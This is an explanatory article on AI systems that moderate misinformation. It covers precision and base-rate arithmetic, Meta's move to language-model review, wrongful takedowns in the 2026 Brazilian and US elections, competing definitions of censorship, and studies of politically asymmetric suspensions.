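# Can AI Systems That Counter Misinformation Avoid Becoming Censors?

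## What do these AI systems do, and when does that amount to censorship?

Social media platforms, governments and groups of volunteers use artificial intelligence (AI) to find false claims online and delete them, show them to fewer people, attach a correction, or warn readers in advance. False or misleading claims are called misinformation, or disinformation when someone spreads them with intent to deceive. Most of the work against both falls under content moderation, a platform's decisions to remove, demote, label or leave up what its users post.

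Platforms automated moderation gradually. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, traces the change from spam filters and keyword blacklists to tools that recognise copies of known terrorist or child abuse material. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. In 2020 the pandemic left platforms with fewer human moderators just as misinformation surged, and they relied far more on software. In March 2026 Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that more advanced AI would take over more of its enforcement in the next few years. It said people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against a disabled account.

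Terrorist propaganda is easier to moderate than misinformation. An ISIS recruiting video breaks a platform's rules whether or not its claims are true, but a platform can identify a claim as false only if someone has already established the facts. Every system that counters misinformation therefore relies on a standard of truth that comes from somewhere else. If that standard is bad, or the software misapplies a good one, the system will suppress claims that are true, lawful or merely unpopular.

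### Where the standard comes from

Much automated moderation relies on a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to belong to a category such as "misleading". Its builders collect a large set of posts and have fact-checkers, subject experts, officials or ordinary users label them. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels, and the platform then runs the model on posts that nobody has labelled. A plain classifier predicts which posts its labellers would have called misleading, without checking whether the claims are true, so it reproduces their mistakes across far more posts than people could review. Poor labels therefore make the model less reliable. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistent and biased labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired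 few annotators who spoke the languages.

Newer systems often use a language model, an AI model that learns from text and can write, classify and answer questions. An operator can give it written rules, and sometimes search results or published fact-checks, and avoid much of the work of labelling examples. The standard for what counts as misinformation then comes from the rules, the choice of sources and what the model learned in training, which makes it harder to trace.

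In practice, training a system to defend a consensus means giving it one of these agreed views as its standard, so it matters a great deal whose view it is. Expert consensus is the agreement of scientists or professional fact-checkers. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, report 439 independent fact-checking projects in 111 countries as of May 2024. They consider the experts reliable but far too few for the volume of posts.

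Official consensus is the position of a ministry, a court or an election authority. Software for enforcing official standards at scale already exists. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company restricted over 27 million pieces of content under local laws in the second half of 2025, and a few countries require it to do so automatically. Those restrictions enforce laws, but the same software could enforce a ministry's view of the facts.

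Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), relies on cross-party consensus. Users write and rate short corrections, and X shows a note to everyone only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. "Cross-party" is a loose description, since the algorithm estimates who usually disagrees from how people rated earlier notes and has no data on their party. Augenstein and colleagues object that the method treats facts as something to negotiate, which professional fact-checkers have traditionally refused to do.

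Suppose a nurse posts that the tap water in her city contains dangerous levels of lead, and the city's water authority has declared the water safe. Under an official standard, her claim is false. Toxicologists can say what level of lead is dangerous, but unless one of them has tested the water, an expert standard can't yet settle the claim. Raters may split along their usual lines, in which case no note appears. One standard can also feed into another. If a fact-checker phones the water authority and prints its answer, an official view is presented as an expert one, and a classifier trained on that fact-check will apply it to other posts.

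### One post, from detection to appeal

The system first has to find the nurse's post. Augenstein and colleagues explain that on X, TikTok and Meta's apps, an automated classifier screens every new post for severe harms such as calls for violence, child exploitation and drug dealing, and blocks what it detects. User reports catch some of the harmful posts it misses. A post about tap water would pass this screen. On a platform that also moderates health claims, a second classifier might score it 0.83 out of 1 for "misleading". That score reflects how closely the post resembles others that labellers marked as misleading, not how much lead is in the water.

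The platform then compares the score with a threshold above which the system acts. It might act automatically above 0.95 and send anything between 0.7 and 0.95, including the nurse's post, to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more falsehoods but also more true claims, and someone at the company has to decide how to balance the two. Jeffrey Howard, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* entry, points out that a platform that moves quickly in a crisis, as platforms did over Covid, will inevitably take down more legitimate speech.

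If the nurse is right and the platform acts anyway, the result is a false positive, an action against an acceptable post. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system wrongly acts on, while precision is the share of posts acted on that deserved it. People often confuse the two, but they can differ widely depending on the base rate, the share of all posts that are false or break the rules. When violations are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most of the removed posts were acceptable. Meta, for instance, reports as "enforcement precision" that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That figure is a share of everything users posted, not of the posts Meta removed, so it does not show how many removals were mistaken as a share of all removals.

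Another measure is readers' discernment, which is how well they tell true claims from false ones, not how much they believe overall. A warning that leaves people doubting the nurse and the water authority equally has not improved their discernment.

In the European Union, a platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or the platform's own rules must send the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the statement to name the rule, disclose any use of automated means and explain how to seek redress. Platforms must also accept complaints, free of charge, for at least six months.

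The European Commission counted 3.8 billion of these statements from platforms in six months of 2026 and put the share of fully automated decisions at 43%. The total is nearly useless for gauging what happens to speech. Maynard found that Google Shopping files the large majority of the statements, almost all of them for delisted products. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, is more informative. Software enforced the vast majority of the decisions in that study.

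Appeal is the last step, and it is weak in practice. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms outside the courts, reports that platforms could not or would not supply the content it needed for a review in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that users had more trouble getting wrongful removals reversed since the company cut its human reviewers. Meta replied that users can appeal and that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people do.

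### From removal to prebunking

A platform that doubts the nurse has several responses open to it. They run roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Action | What it does to the nurse's post |
|---|---|
| Removal | Nobody can see it, and repeated removals may cost her the account. |
| Demotion | It stays up, but the ranking software shows it to fewer people. |
| Label | It stays up with a warning or a verdict, which may cover it until the reader clicks. |
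| Added note | It stays up with a short correction or some missing context beneath it. |
| Answer on request | Nothing changes, but a reader who asks an AI system about the claim gets an assessment. |
| Prebunking | Nothing changes, but readers have already met a warning about such claims or the techniques behind them. |

The order reflects how forceful each action is, which is only part of the danger. Removal is easy to notice, but an author whose post is demoted without notice may conclude that nobody cares about lead. Platforms also combine actions. Meta used to stop its algorithms from promoting posts that outside fact-checkers had labelled false, so labelled posts also lost audience. In January 2025 the company announced that it would replace those fact-checkers with a system of notes, which don't reduce a post's reach.

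Mild measures can still do harm when they are mistaken. Augenstein and colleagues cite studies in which expert warning labels reduced belief in false claims and their spread, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. A label wrongly applied to a true claim would presumably hurt it in the same way. Prebunking doesn't act on individual posts, so the nurse would have nothing to appeal.

### The dispute over the word

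Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt holds that only government officials, or people working at their behest, can censor protected expression. He restated this position in *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026), after a federal court blocked a US policy of refusing visas to fact-checkers and moderation staff. In his view, a platform that deletes a post is using its own freedom of association to decide what it will carry.

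The best argument for this position is about the difference in power between states and platforms. Moses (2024), a former content moderator, argues in *The Word Censorship Has An Actual Meaning* that a state can threaten a speaker with violence or prison, while a platform can at most close the account, and the banned user can go to a rival with looser rules. There is also a practical argument against writing the wide meaning into law. A Texas statute treated any step that makes a post less visible as censorship and forbade large platforms to take such steps on the basis of viewpoint. Reason (2022) observed that this would bar them from favouring true scientific claims over demonstrably false ones. A federal appeals court let the law stand in 2022, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2024.

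On the other side, the philosopher J.P. Messina argues in *Private Censorship* that private actors can be censors too. His examples include the German students who burned "anti-German" books in 1933, acting independently of the government, and the broadcaster CBS, which cut a satirical song about Chinese censorship from one of its dramas. Messina defines censorship as the attempted suppression of expression because it is dangerous, threatens an orthodoxy or hurts the suppressor's material interests. This definition excludes a teacher who makes pupils raise their hands and an editor who is short of space, but it includes a platform that deletes the nurse's post because it contradicts the accepted view and might start a panic. Messina also draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought social pressure could be a worse tyranny than law because it leaves "fewer means of escape".

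Much of this is a disagreement about vocabulary. In *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate 'Censorship'*, Cohen and Cohen point out that the "government" in "government censorship" would be redundant if only governments could censor. They defend the right of platforms to censor in nearly all cases. Messina thinks a network that cuts a scene showing viewers how to build a bomb is censoring, and is right to. He also opposes a general ban on private censorship because it would give the state new power over newspapers and platforms. Moses, who takes the opposite side, concedes that censorship is a moral as well as a legal concept.

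The substantive disagreement is over whether speakers can go elsewhere. Moses and Messina both rely on that freedom, which speakers have as long as platforms apply different standards. If the big platforms train their models on the same fact-checks, or buy the same model, the nurse will get the same verdict on all of them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Moderation Is Different From Censorship* distinguishes the two by consent. Moderation spares customers what they do not want to see, while censorship is a third party blocking a message that one person wants to send and another wants to receive. The essay proposes a setting called "see banned posts", off by default, that would show removed posts to anyone who turns it on. This works well for harassment, which its targets rarely want to see. It works less well for misinformation, which usually has willing readers, and the case for removing it often rests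 on harm to other people, such as those whom the unvaccinated infect. The essay accepts harm to others as a genuine argument, but says its proponents should openly present it as an argument for censorship.

The simplest approach is to keep both senses of "censorship" and specify which one is meant. In the strict sense, it is suppression of speech by the state, while the broad sense includes suppression by anyone with power over what others can see. If a platform removes the nurse's post on its own initiative, that is censorship only in the broad sense. If the water authority orders the removal, it is also censorship in the strict sense.

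### Four tests

Four questions help distinguish a defensible system from a bad one, which neither sense of "censorship" does. They apply equally to a ministry, a company and a crowd.

1. Does the system hide speech or add to it? Removal and demotion hide. Notes, answers and prebunking add, and a label can do either, depending on whether it covers the post or costs it an audience. Howard sets out a line of argument from Milton and Mill on which suppression is gratuitous wherever arguing back would do the job.

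2. Who sets the standard? A water authority that rules on claims about its own water has an interest in the answer. The choice of labellers matters here, and so does the choice of threshold, which users seldom get to see.

3. Can the speaker contest the decision? She has to know about it first, and then reach a reviewer who has the evidence and the authority to reverse it. EFF wants human moderators to decide all appeals.

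4. Can the system find out that it was wrong? Deletion tends to destroy the evidence of its own mistakes. York and McSherry quote Human Rights Watch on deleted material that may document serious crimes: "There is no way of knowing" how much has gone. The Digital Services Act does make platforms publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. But an error rate depends on what the reviewers check against. A reviewer who compares the nurse's post with the water authority's statement will record its removal as correct, and will go on doing so until somebody tests the water.

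## How often do automated moderators take down posts they should not?

The nearest thing to a direct answer across millions of posts comes from Meta. In January 2025, when the company announced that it would drop its outside fact-checkers, its policy chief Joel Kaplan wrote that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The figure is rough, it covers every rule from spam to nudity, and Kaplan was using it to argue for removing less. Meta now reports a figure of "less than 0.1%". Both can be true if Kaplan's figure is a share of removals and Meta's is a share of all posts. Kaplan put removals at under 1% of what users posted each day, so if a tenth of those were wrong, the mistakes would come to less than 0.1% of all posts.

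### From a written rule to a score

Meta's policies still call for removing some election falsehoods, such as "inaccurate information about when, where, and how to vote" (Meta, 2026). A conventional classifier contains only weights fitted to posts that reviewers had already judged, not the text of the policy. If users start making the same false claim in new slang, the weights don't change until somebody retrains the model.

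An operator can give a language model the rule itself, its exceptions (satire, or quoting a falsehood to correct it), and perhaps the official voting hours. The operator can then get a score by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "violates" and "does not violate", or by running the same question ten times and counting the answers. Removal still depends on a threshold, even if the company doesn't call it one.

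The post "Polls close at 9 tonight, not 8" is a harmful falsehood on most election days, but it is true in a county where a judge has just extended voting by an hour. A model without the court order in its input has only the wording to go on, so it can mistake the true post for a false one.

A model's score is not necessarily the probability that a post breaks a rule, though people tend to read it that way. A score of 0.83 means an 83% chance only if about 83 of every 100 past posts with that score broke the rule. Engineers can adjust a model until its scores match these rates, but the scores stop matching when the mix of posts changes. In a week when violations are a tenth as common, only about a third of the posts that score 0.83 will be violations.

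### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, break a rule. A system that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 9,000 posts correctly and 19,800 by mistake. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that break a rule, is 9,000 out of 28,800, or 31%. If all anyone knows about the nurse's post is that this system flagged it, the odds are better than two to one that it should stay up.

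In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of violations the system catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

precision = (*c* × *b*) / (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, the second term makes up most of the denominator because most posts are acceptable. The next table shows the same system, which catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable posts, at different violation rates. The last column gives the false positive rate the system would need for nine out of ten flags to be right.

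| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | False positive rate needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 70% | about 0.5% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% | about 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% | about 0.01% |

At a base rate of 1%, the builders would have to cut wrong flags twentyfold without catching fewer violations. Real base rates vary about this much. Meta estimated that fake accounts made up roughly 5% of Facebook's daily users worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. False claims about a particular polling place are surely much rarer than that, except perhaps on election day.

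Overall accuracy doesn't show how often a system takes down posts it should not. The system in the example gets 97.9% of its decisions right, but a system that never flagged anything would get 99% right.

The usual way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold for removing a post. The figures below are invented, but they illustrate a general pattern. They show one classifier at three thresholds, applied to the same million posts, 10,000 of which break the rules.

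| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Acceptable posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 4,950 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 495 | 89% |

At the top setting, nearly nine in ten of the company's removals are correct, but most of the posts it promised to remove stay up. No setting eliminates both wrongful removals and missed posts. Only a better model or better information about each post can do that.

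Platforms can improve precision by limiting which posts the model scores. If the same system scores only posts that users have reported, and a fifth of those break the rule, its precision rises to 92%. But users also report posts they merely dislike, and an organised group can mass-report a truthful post.

Platforms can also check the model's flags before removing posts. Suppose human reviewers look at all 28,800 flagged posts, uphold 95% of the real violations and mistakenly uphold 10% of the wrong flags. The platform then removes 8,550 bad posts and 1,980 acceptable ones, for a precision of 81%, close to Kaplan's one or two mistakes in ten. This only works if the reviewers make different mistakes from the classifier. A reviewer misled by the same wording, or a second model trained on the same labels, will uphold many of the wrong flags.

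### What auditors have measured

Outsiders can't see a platform's thresholds, but they can test the moderation services that vendors sell to websites and apps. A customer sends such a service a piece of text and gets back a score or a verdict. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five of these services. The services missed hate speech that relied on coded language, and flagged people arguing against hate or using a reclaimed slur about themselves. A word that merely named a group, such as "black", could count towards a hateful score. The researchers want vendors to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds, since a small website that keeps the default is relying on someone else's choice of trade-off between these errors.

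Whether a post gets flagged can also depend on the vendor. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups through seven systems, among them OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Perspective. The same sentence often got markedly different scores. The Annenberg School for Communication, where the work was done, gives the example of a sentence that calls everyone in a group "great people" but uses a slur for the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful whatever surrounded it, while other systems seemed to go by the friendly sentiment. Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, but greater ability doesn't resolve that disagreement, because someone still has to decide whether the rule forbids the slur itself or hostility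 toward the group.

Both audits cover hate speech, which can mostly be judged from the sentence itself, so there is little reason to expect these services to do better on misinformation and some reason to expect them to do worse. The audits also don't show how many posts real platforms wrongly remove, which depends on how common violating posts are, the threshold each customer picks and whether anyone checks the result.

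Platforms hold the data on wrongful takedowns, and some of it has become public only through leaks. The documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta included an error figure, which York and McSherry call "jarring", for the algorithms that detect terrorist content. Language caused much of Meta's trouble in those years. Valérie Bélair-Gagnon, a journalism scholar, writes on the law blog Balkinization that the same leak showed Meta's systems could not handle Amharic and Oromo during the Tigray war in Ethiopia, where calls for ethnic violence stayed up for days.

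Reversal rates, the share of decisions that a platform undoes after a complaint, are a poor measure of error. If the platform in the earlier example removed all 28,800 flagged posts without review, 19,800 of those removals would be wrong. If users appealed one in ten of the wrongful removals and won half of those appeals, the platform would restore 990 posts and could report a reversal rate of 3.4%, even though 69% of its removals were wrong. A low reversal rate may mean that the platform made good decisions or that users have given up on appealing. Outsiders can interpret the rate only if the platform also publishes how many people appealed, who or what decided the appeals, and how many decisions proved correct in a random sample of those that nobody appealed.

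### Meta hands review to language models

Meta is the best-documented case of a platform moving moderation from people to language models. In May 2025 it was already relying more on AI for enforcement, and it reported that language models had begun to outperform humans in some policy areas (WYSU, 2025). In March 2026 it announced that it would cut back on the human reviewers it had for years paid firms such as Accenture to supply, in favour of tools built on large language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026).

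Meta said it would deploy these systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and it reported some early results. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had noticed, and better detection of impostors cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. These would be substantial gains, but they all concern scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and solicitation, where moderators rarely have to judge whether a political claim is true.

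By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that Meta used to send to people, and the company was aiming for 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). The title of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) goes further than that account, in which 90% is a share of the work in certain categories. Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations.

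Meta employees were less confident. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports one insider's complaint that the models still removed harmless posts or shadow-banned them (cut their reach without telling the author). The insider also thought the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight. The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though the company denies that cost is the reason.

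The Decoder also reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had told staff to switch to its own new model, Muse Spark. Meta had promised in March that the shift to AI would not change its Community Standards, the written rules for users. But the audits of hate speech services suggest that changing the model can change the verdict on a post even when the rules stay the same. The models also learn from past decisions by human reviewers, which would weaken them as a second check.

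Complaints continued through the year. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) described users who had lost Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and could often appeal only to another AI system. This seems inconsistent with Meta's assurance in March that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. In *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026), the trainer said human reviewers remain essential, out of concern that the software would miss harmful material. The employees who spoke to the Guardian in November were more concerned with wrongful removals and how hard it had become to undo them.

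### Three restrictions in an election season

Brazil voted on 4 October 2026, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva advanced to a runoff against Flávio Bolsonaro on 25 October. On 10 October, Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring Bolsonaro through biased algorithms and AI restrictions. Wallace reports that the campaign alleged Meta had limited the sharing of some of Lula's posts, and that its automatic translation had reversed the meaning of comments, in one case changing a description of Bolsonaro from "future prisoner" to "future president".

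On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally and set a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day it did not comply. The court found Meta's first response insufficient, and on 19 October gave it 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. In its filing, Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account. It denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case, claiming that Meta had treated it unfairly too. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that Meta had still not fully complied, partly because it had not explained how its AI tool handles content about each candidate. Federal prosecutors, who had opened their own inquiry into account takedowns, filed a civil suit on 21 October. Lula won the election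 with 51.8% of the valid votes. By early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

In the United States, the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, held a national day of action on 17 October to encourage early voting. Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 pm, when the events were at their height. The public could not see the account for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not get back in for several hours.

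Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, first blamed the removal of the No Kings Instagram account on unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he blamed a tool, built on Anthropic's AI model Claude, that had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags. *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (The News International, 2026) reports that the tool read roughly four times as fast as a person. *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) quotes Stone's statement that the bursts of requests "resembled automated bot traffic" and led Meta's protections to take down the account by mistake, for which he apologised.

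On 20 October the Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, issued a statement on both cases. Its co-chairs wrote that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error. They asked why the coalition was not in cross-check, a programme that lets Meta designate important civic accounts so that a person reviews any penalty before it takes effect. They blamed over-enforcement of Meta's fraud policies for the trouble with Lula's advertising accounts, and thought the company should have escalated the case to expert reviewers. They also objected that Meta publishes measures of activity, such as the number of accounts removed, but none that show whether its enforcement works.

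A week later, Instagram suspended "Latinos Con Angie", the page that the campaign of Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Nixon was holding a rally at the time in Osceola County, home to a large Puerto Rican community. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the notice she received cited Meta's rules on "account integrity" and gave her until 25 April 2027 to appeal, although the election was seven days away. Meta restored the page by early the next morning and again blamed its systems.

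Cross-check could have prevented some of this. If a person has to approve every penalty against a campaign, the errors that make the news should become rarer. But a list of important accounts doesn't change the error rate for everyone else, including people like the nurse.

### Was any of this misinformation enforcement?

On the public evidence, none of the restrictions came from a system that had judged a claim to be false.

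| Case | What acted, as far as is public | Did it judge a claim false? |
|---|---|---|
| Lula's advertising accounts | Fraud policies, according to the Oversight Board | No |
| Limits on sharing Lula's posts | Disputed; Meta cites technical errors | Not established |
| Comments about Bolsonaro | Automatic translation | No |
| No Kings account | Network security, looking for bots | No |
| "Latinos Con Angie" | Rules on account integrity | No sign of it in the notice |
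| Amnesty International's test advertisements | Advertising review | Yes, and it let most of them through |

The last row is the one clear case of misinformation enforcement, and the error there was under-enforcement. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) describes how the organisation submitted 15 advertisements in Brazilian Portuguese to Facebook before the election, making sure that none would run. Meta's system failed to catch more than half of those that carried election disinformation. Fifteen advertisements are too few to give a precise miss rate, but the result shows that a company can have strict automation in one part and lax automation in another. The Oversight Board has complained of both over-enforcement that suppresses political speech and under-enforcement that weakens elections.

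Bélair-Gagnon argues that this pattern arises because platforms automate the detection of harm more readily than the detection of falsehood, since harm carries legal risks and frightens advertisers. That fits Meta's March results, which involved scams and impostors. Critics who cite the No Kings suspension as proof that AI fact-checking silences dissent have the wrong example, because no machine had assessed what the coalition was saying. The suspension was still wrong, and for 90 minutes it had the same effect on the coalition as censorship.

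The incidents are still relevant to misinformation systems, which work in a similar way. In each incident, software acted on a pattern that usually indicates abuse, and a person stepped in only afterwards. Few legitimate political accounts read hashtags at four times human speed, so a bot detector that flags this will usually be right. But it will also flag a campaign that has just started using AI tools, and this mistake is most likely when the campaign is busiest.

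### What is known about intent

Suspicion of Meta has some basis. WYSU's 2025 report describes Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win Trump's favour, and No Kings exists to oppose Trump. In Brazil, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's had not. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which weakens a purely technical explanation. Stone also changed his explanation within a day, which gives people reason to doubt later ones.

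None of this shows that anyone at Meta meant to help one side. According to Folha, the engineers in those internal messages spoke of technical failures, and Bolsonaro's campaign had complaints of its own. Meta restored both American accounts within hours, which makes sabotage seem unlikely, though a few hours can be enough to spoil a rally. A fault can also affect one candidate more than another without anyone intending it, if that candidate's campaign buys more advertising or opponents report it more often. We can't tell from three prominent cases whether errors fall more heavily on one political side, intentionally or not, because reporters seldom hear about accounts that aren't famous.

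The Brazilian court came closest to asking for the right evidence when it told Meta to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. A useful answer would be a log of every automatic restriction on both campaigns, with the rule, score, time and duration of each, and the same log for a sample of other campaigns. An outside analyst could then test whether the difference in restrictions between the candidates was larger than chance and their different levels of activity would explain, though not whether anyone intended it.

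### Do people make more mistakes?

Meta tells its critics that its language models make fewer mistakes than the people they replace, and it may well be right. Tired contractors who rush through disturbing posts make mistakes too, and two people can interpret the same rule differently. A language model can read every post with the whole policy in its input, in far more languages than any team of reviewers could cover. Critics who compare the models with a perfect reviewer hold them to a standard that human moderators never met.

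The 13% figure only compares the models' error rate with that of human reviewers, so it does not show how often the models wrongly remove posts. If reviewers were wrong in 10% of cases, the models would be wrong in 8.7%, and if reviewers were wrong in 30%, the models would be wrong in about 26%. The figure also combines wrongful removals, such as a true post taken down, with missed violations, such as a scam left up, although these harm users in different ways. Because it is an average, a model can make fewer errors than people overall and still do worse on some kinds of content, such as satire in Portuguese.

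The number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions a platform makes. Software makes each decision cheaper, so a platform can afford to make more of them. If the error rate falls by 13% but the number of decisions grows by 15%, the platform makes about as many mistakes as before.

The results of Meta's test also depend on what counted as an error. If the models learned from reviewers' past decisions, the test needed a better reference than those same decisions, such as the judgments of a panel of experts who spent longer on each post. Otherwise a model that copied the reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes, would get a perfect score.

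A fair comparison of human reviewers and models would not be hard to design. An independent group would draw random samples of posts that the system removed, posts that it flagged but a reviewer cleared, and posts that it left alone. The ordinary reviewers and the models would judge the same posts without seeing each other's verdicts. Their errors would be measured against the verdicts of a panel with more time, which would include speakers of each language and people with relevant expertise. For misinformation, the panel would also record whether there was enough evidence to reach a verdict. There would not be enough for the nurse's post, for example, until someone sampled the water. The group would then publish how often people and models wrongly removed posts and how often they missed violations, by rule and by language, along with the base rates and thresholds.

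A sample of only about 1,000 removals would be enough to estimate precision, the share of removals that were correct, to within three percentage points. Measuring what the system misses takes much more work, because if 0.1% of posts break the rules, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten violations.

During elections, the average matters less than the worst hours, so the figures would also need to show how long each wrongful restriction lasted and which campaigns it affected. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that Wallace cites, called it "an untested proposition" to rely on automated and crowdsourced systems as the main oversight in a fast-moving election. Meta has the data to test this. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked the company to create a measurable framework for its election work and share the metrics, and the Board was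 still asking in October 2026.

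## Are the systems politically biased?

People make three claims when they call a moderation system politically biased, often all at once. The most common is that the system sanctions one side more often, by removing more of its posts or suspending more of its accounts. The second is that the system mistakenly acts against one side's acceptable posts more often than the other's. Brazil's electoral prosecutors made a claim of this kind when they argued that Meta's errors varied by candidate. The third is that the definition of misinformation itself favors one side, so a system could apply it without a single mistake and still be unfair.

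A system can be politically biased by sanctioning one side more often, by making more errors against one side, or by applying a slanted standard, and each claim needs different evidence. Critics of the platforms mostly have evidence of unequal sanctions, because anyone can count suspended accounts, and they tend to treat it as proof of the other two.

### Whom Twitter suspended after the 2020 election

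Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, tested that inference. They randomly sampled 9,000 users from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags on Twitter in October 2020. Half of the sample had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, so accounts in the Trump group were 4.4 times as likely to have been suspended.

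The researchers then looked at which news sites the same people had linked to in the month before the election. They chose the 20 sites with the most traffic in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news) and asked eight professional fact-checkers how trustworthy each one was. Since many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, they also asked 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. By this panel's ratings, the median user of the Trump hashtag had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median user of the Biden hashtag. The Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when only the Republicans' ratings counted.

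The panel does not seem to have marked sites down just for being conservative. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the New York Post and the Daily Mail got relatively high ratings, as did the New York Times and ABC News, while sites such as Before It's News and Real News Right Now ranked at the bottom. Mosleh and colleagues found similar patterns in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023 and people in 16 countries.

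So a platform that applied neutral rules evenly would probably still have suspended more Trump supporters than Biden supporters in 2020. The study doesn't establish whether Twitter did so. Nobody outside the company knows why it suspended each account, and the researchers did not check whether any of the suspensions were mistakes. The pro-Trump accounts also scored higher on an estimate of how likely they were to be bots, which is a reason for suspension that has little to do with truth. The nine months also include January 2021, when Twitter purged accounts tied to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the US Capitol.

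*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) quotes David Rand, a co-author of the study, as saying that the suspension gap is "not evidence of bias". He is right that neutral rules could produce the gap, but biased rules could too, and the announcement concedes that the analysis does not rule out bias. Rand also cautioned that people who post campaign hashtags are not typical Americans and that the pattern may differ at other times. *Reason* similarly argues that Trump supporters had an obvious motive to share claims about a stolen election in 2020, while Democrats had a motive to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016.

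### A bad site is not the same as a false post

The obvious objection to the study is that a site's reputation is a poor measure of whether a post is true. Unreliable sites publish some true stories, reliable sites make errors, and most posts contain no link. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) accept this objection in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* and respond with data from X's cross-party Community Notes, which assess individual posts.

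Researchers examined 218,382 notes that users had proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the person followed. Republicans had written 60% of the posts that attracted a proposed note. That gap could reflect Democrats' eagerness to correct Republicans, but it was wider among the notes that raters from both camps found helpful. Of those 19,569 notes, 70% were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats' posts. Republicans' share was highest on health (82%) and lowest on the economy (64%).

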